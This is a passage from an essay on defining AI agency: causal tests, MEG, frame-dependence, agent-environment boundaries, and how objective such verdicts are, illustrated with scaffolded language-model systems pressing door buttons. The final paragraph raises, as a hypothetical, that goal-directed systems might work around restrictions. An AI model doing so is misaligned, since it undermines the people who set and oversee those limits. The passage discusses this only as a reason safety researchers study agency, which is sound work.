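The number of agents can change too. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each possible action will bring, and an actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. In Kenton and colleagues' detailed model, the actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is

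−(R − Y)²,

where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its estimate is accurate. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world, the critic revises its estimates. The actor changes its policy only because the critic's advice has changed, and would carry on as before if the experimenter held the critic's policy fixed. The actor and the critic have different utilities, so the procedure finds two agents. A coarser model that leaves out some of the variables contains only one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

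A scaffolded system could have the same design, with one language model estimating how likely each button is to work and another pressing the button with the higher estimate. The detailed model of the system would then have two agents at the door, and the coarse model would have one.

A system's MEG depends on which goals we allow. If each wiring is equally likely and the door is the only allowed target, the always-left script has a MEG of 0. If we also allow goals about which button gets pressed, the goal "press left" predicts the script perfectly, and the script's MEG rises to 1 bit. Adding the user's instruction to the target likewise raises the MEG of a scaffolded system that opens or shuts the door on request.

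**Origin of the goal.** If a user writes "open the door", and the system keeps track of its results and copes with every swap, it passes the causal test. It fails if we also require the goal to belong to the system in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense, although adding this requirement doesn't change what the system presses in any situation. Much of computer science has no such requirement. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, for example, treats the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment, because the function defines the problem that the agent's designer has to solve. Under that approach, an agent need not even represent its utility function.

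**Threshold or degree.** A system that presses the working button 90% of the time has a MEG of 0.53 bits, and one that presses it 95% of the time has a MEG of 0.71 bits. If only systems above 0.6 bits count as agents, the second system is an agent and the first is not, although they differ by only one correct press in twenty. Without a cutoff, the second is somewhat more goal-directed than the first.

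Some authors avoid a single cutoff. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long its goals persist. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and notes that researchers may disagree about which level counts as agency. Philosophers writing about free will and morality, for example, typically mean level 4. A researcher who means level 1 and another who means level 4 can give opposite verdicts on a scaffolded system even if they agree on everything it can do.

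### Four commitments

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a general conclusion from choices like these. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. They start from the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they divide into four properties. An agent is an individual, is the source of its actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To judge whether a system has these properties, an observer has to make four commitments, which together form the frame:

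1. a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
2. a basis for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, such as a set of causal variables;
3. a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones;
4. a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

On individuality, Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that important facts about an agent can depend on which one we choose. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They concede that individuality may be a special case, because drawing the boundary is how we pick out the system. Different verdicts for different systems are unsurprising, so the argument depends on the other three claims.

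The next claim is that the source of an action depends on the choice of causal variables, so a system can count as an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, and we need a causal model to state the difference precisely. Kenton and colleagues had already written that what counts as a decision or a utility in such a model depends on the frame. The thermostat illustrates the claim better than the thermometer does, since it fails the causal test alone but passes together with its designers. All three models of the thermometer contain a decision and a utility, so it isn't a good example.

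Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary". We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They support this claim with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, to rule out uninteresting answers.

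The last claim concerns adaptation. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if we regard the policy as one fixed function. An example is the dispute over whether a record of failed presses changes a scaffolded system's policy.

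Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because it combines properties that do. This doesn't follow. Suppose a system is the source of its actions only if we draw its boundary narrowly, and adapts only if we draw it widely. Both properties depend on the frame, but the system never has both at once, so it isn't an agent in any frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and acknowledge that they don't define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof. Their conclusion still seems right for scaffolded systems, since changing a single choice reversed the verdict in several of the examples above.

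The choice of frame isn't entirely arbitrary, because Kenton and colleagues set requirements that rule out many frames, though many others remain open. It must be clear how to measure and intervene on every variable, and the value of one variable must never logically exclude a value of another. A modeller who describes a single press with separate variables for "the left button was pressed" and "the right button was pressed" breaks the second requirement, because if one is true, the other must be false.

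### The boundary and the best policy

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives some mathematical support to the claim about boundaries. Its example is a program that learns to play a video game and shrinks each screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of its environment. Many learning algorithms do the same thing either way, but the optimal policy can differ because it depends on what information we assume the agent has.

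To see why, suppose the door is a simulation that draws a random number between 0 and 1 before each press. With the usual wiring, the left button opens the door if the number is below 0.9, and the right button opens it otherwise. If the number is hidden in the environment, the best policy is to always press left, which succeeds 90% of the time. If we draw the boundary so that the agent observes the number, the best policy is to press whichever button will open the door, which always succeeds.

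A script that always presses left succeeds 90% of the time wherever the boundary is drawn, but its regret, the quantity in Richens and Everitt's theorem, is 0 by the first standard and 0.1 by the second. Jiang likewise distinguishes the expected return of a fixed policy, which doesn't depend on the boundary, from the optimal policy and its value, which do.

The difference can matter in practice. In another of Jiang's examples, a learner tries to imitate an expert in a game that ends in one of two rooms, each with its own winning move. The learner can't tell the rooms apart and has to guess the move, so it needs to use the earlier part of the game to make one room as likely as possible. The expert can tell them apart and always wins, so it has no reason to steer toward either room. Its demonstrations may therefore be useless to the learner, even though the expert is optimal by its own standard.

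The boundary can also move while a system learns. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the usual distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, if a scaffolded system learned to edit its own notes reliably, it might go from simply reading them to using them much as we use memory.

These results concern what an agent should do or can control, and they don't determine whether something is an agent. They still affect any criterion that compares a system with an optimal policy, because that comparison has no definite answer until someone draws the boundary.

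### Can a relative verdict be objective?

In a footnote, Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system.

One reply is that a fact can be both relative and objective. A passenger sitting on a train moves at 0 km/h relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and anyone can check both speeds.

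We can test this reply on the door example. Suppose two researchers agree that the system consists of the model, its instruction, its record and the code that presses the buttons. They agree to include the press, the circuit and the door as variables, to allow only the door as a goal, and to watch twenty presses after each swap. They also agree on how much the presses may vary by chance. Once they have agreed on all this, neither can choose the verdict. If the system keeps pressing a dead button more often when the door happens to open, it fails, even if both researchers expected it to pass.

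People can also make mistakes within a frame. Kenton and colleagues describe an incorrect model of the actor-critic system that treats only the critic as an agent. This model wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward. Their own procedure also wrongly merges a person and a robot into one agent when the two share a utility. They hope to correct this, which would make no sense if every count of agents were equally good.

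Other work combines stipulation and testing in the same way. Evans (2025), in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, describes how causal relations depend on a choice of how finely to describe a system but must also hold up under a range of interventions. If depending on such a choice made agency subjective, it would make causation subjective too. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to several choices, including what counts as outside and how far ahead to look. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary observer effect, and it compares systems only when the choices match.

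One limit of the reply is that a frame can decide the verdict in advance. If my principle for recognising meaningful goals is "only living things have them", I will find that no language model is an agent, and so will everyone else who uses my frame, but our agreement is not evidence about language models. Researchers therefore need to choose the frame before the test and describe it in terms that leave the result open.

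Agency also differs from speed in how we can compare frames. If we know the passenger's speed relative to the train and the train's speed relative to the track, we can calculate the passenger's speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues give no such rule for converting a verdict on agency from one frame to another. Kenton and colleagues work through one example of removing and merging variables, and leave the general question to later work. Without a rule, we can have many objective facts of the form "this is an agent relative to that frame" and not know how they relate to one another.

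That is a weaker kind of objectivity than Kagan and colleagues want, but their own criterion is no more objective, since it also depends on what we count as a system's rule and what we count as its memory.

### Choosing a frame by how well it predicts

If several frames are available, we could prefer the one that best predicts what the system does. Abel and colleagues mention this as a way to make Dennett's intentional stance precise, but don't develop the idea.

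The proposal gives a sensible result in some cases. Suppose each wiring is in place half the time, and a scaffolded system presses the working button 90% of the time. An observer who leaves the wiring out of the model sees left and right presses about equally often and can only guess. An observer who includes the wiring and assumes that the system wants the door open can predict its presses 0.53 bits better than guessing. The second frame has more predictive power, and in that frame the system looks like an agent.

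If the system always switches after two failures in a row, a third observer who knows this rule and has the record can do better still, predicting every press, a gain of a full bit, without mentioning a goal. Similarly, anyone with a language model's weights and enough computing power could predict its output probabilities exactly, or very nearly. If only accuracy mattered, the best frame would usually be a detailed mechanical description with no agents in it.

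We therefore have to weigh a description's accuracy against its complexity, as Orseau and colleagues do when they compare agents with devices. But the complexity depends on what the observer already knows. A user who has only the instruction and an engineer who has the weights could reasonably choose different descriptions of the same system.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that a policy for one binary decision already has a very short description, so describing it in terms of a goal can't shorten it. Compression also ignores what a system would do in other circumstances. A useful principle would therefore have to favor descriptions that correctly predict how the system responds to interventions, including interventions nobody has tried.

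Several frames could still predict behavior equally well. For example, when every report is true, the goal of opening the door and the goal of reading that it has opened give the same predictions. Predictive power is a good reason to reject a frame that predicts badly, but it will often leave more than one frame to choose from.

### What more data could settle

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could test. They could disconnect the buttons and see whether a scaffolded system settles on one policy. They could also repeat the blocks experiment with current reasoning models, and check whether a system's preferences stay consistent over thousands of real actions as well as in forced choices between sentences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's 2024 verdict could also change, because it was based partly on the memory and tools that systems lacked at the time.

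Other disagreements would remain even with complete information because they are about what "agent" means. Suppose two researchers have every log of the system at the door and know what it would do after any change to the wiring. One says it is an agent because it adapts, while the other disagrees because it doesn't maintain itself and nothing is good or bad for it. They predict the same presses, so observing more of them wouldn't settle the disagreement.

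Asking each side what result would change its mind helps distinguish disagreements about definitions from disagreements about facts. Evidence could count against Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that language models don't notice their own errors, but not against their requirement that an agent maintain itself, because that requirement is part of their definition. Whether a given system meets the requirement is still a factual question.

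People don't have to settle on one meaning of agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a demanding concept based on deliberation with a model of the world, but allows that different fields may need different concepts. Asking about self-maintenance makes sense for a biologist who wants to know what separates a bacterium from a thermostat. The causal test is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a system will find another way to its goal after someone blocks the usual one.

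Data can help with that choice too, though less directly. If systems that passed the causal test turned out to be much more likely to work around restrictions, safety researchers would have a reason to call those systems "agents", but this wouldn't show that the biologist's definition was false.
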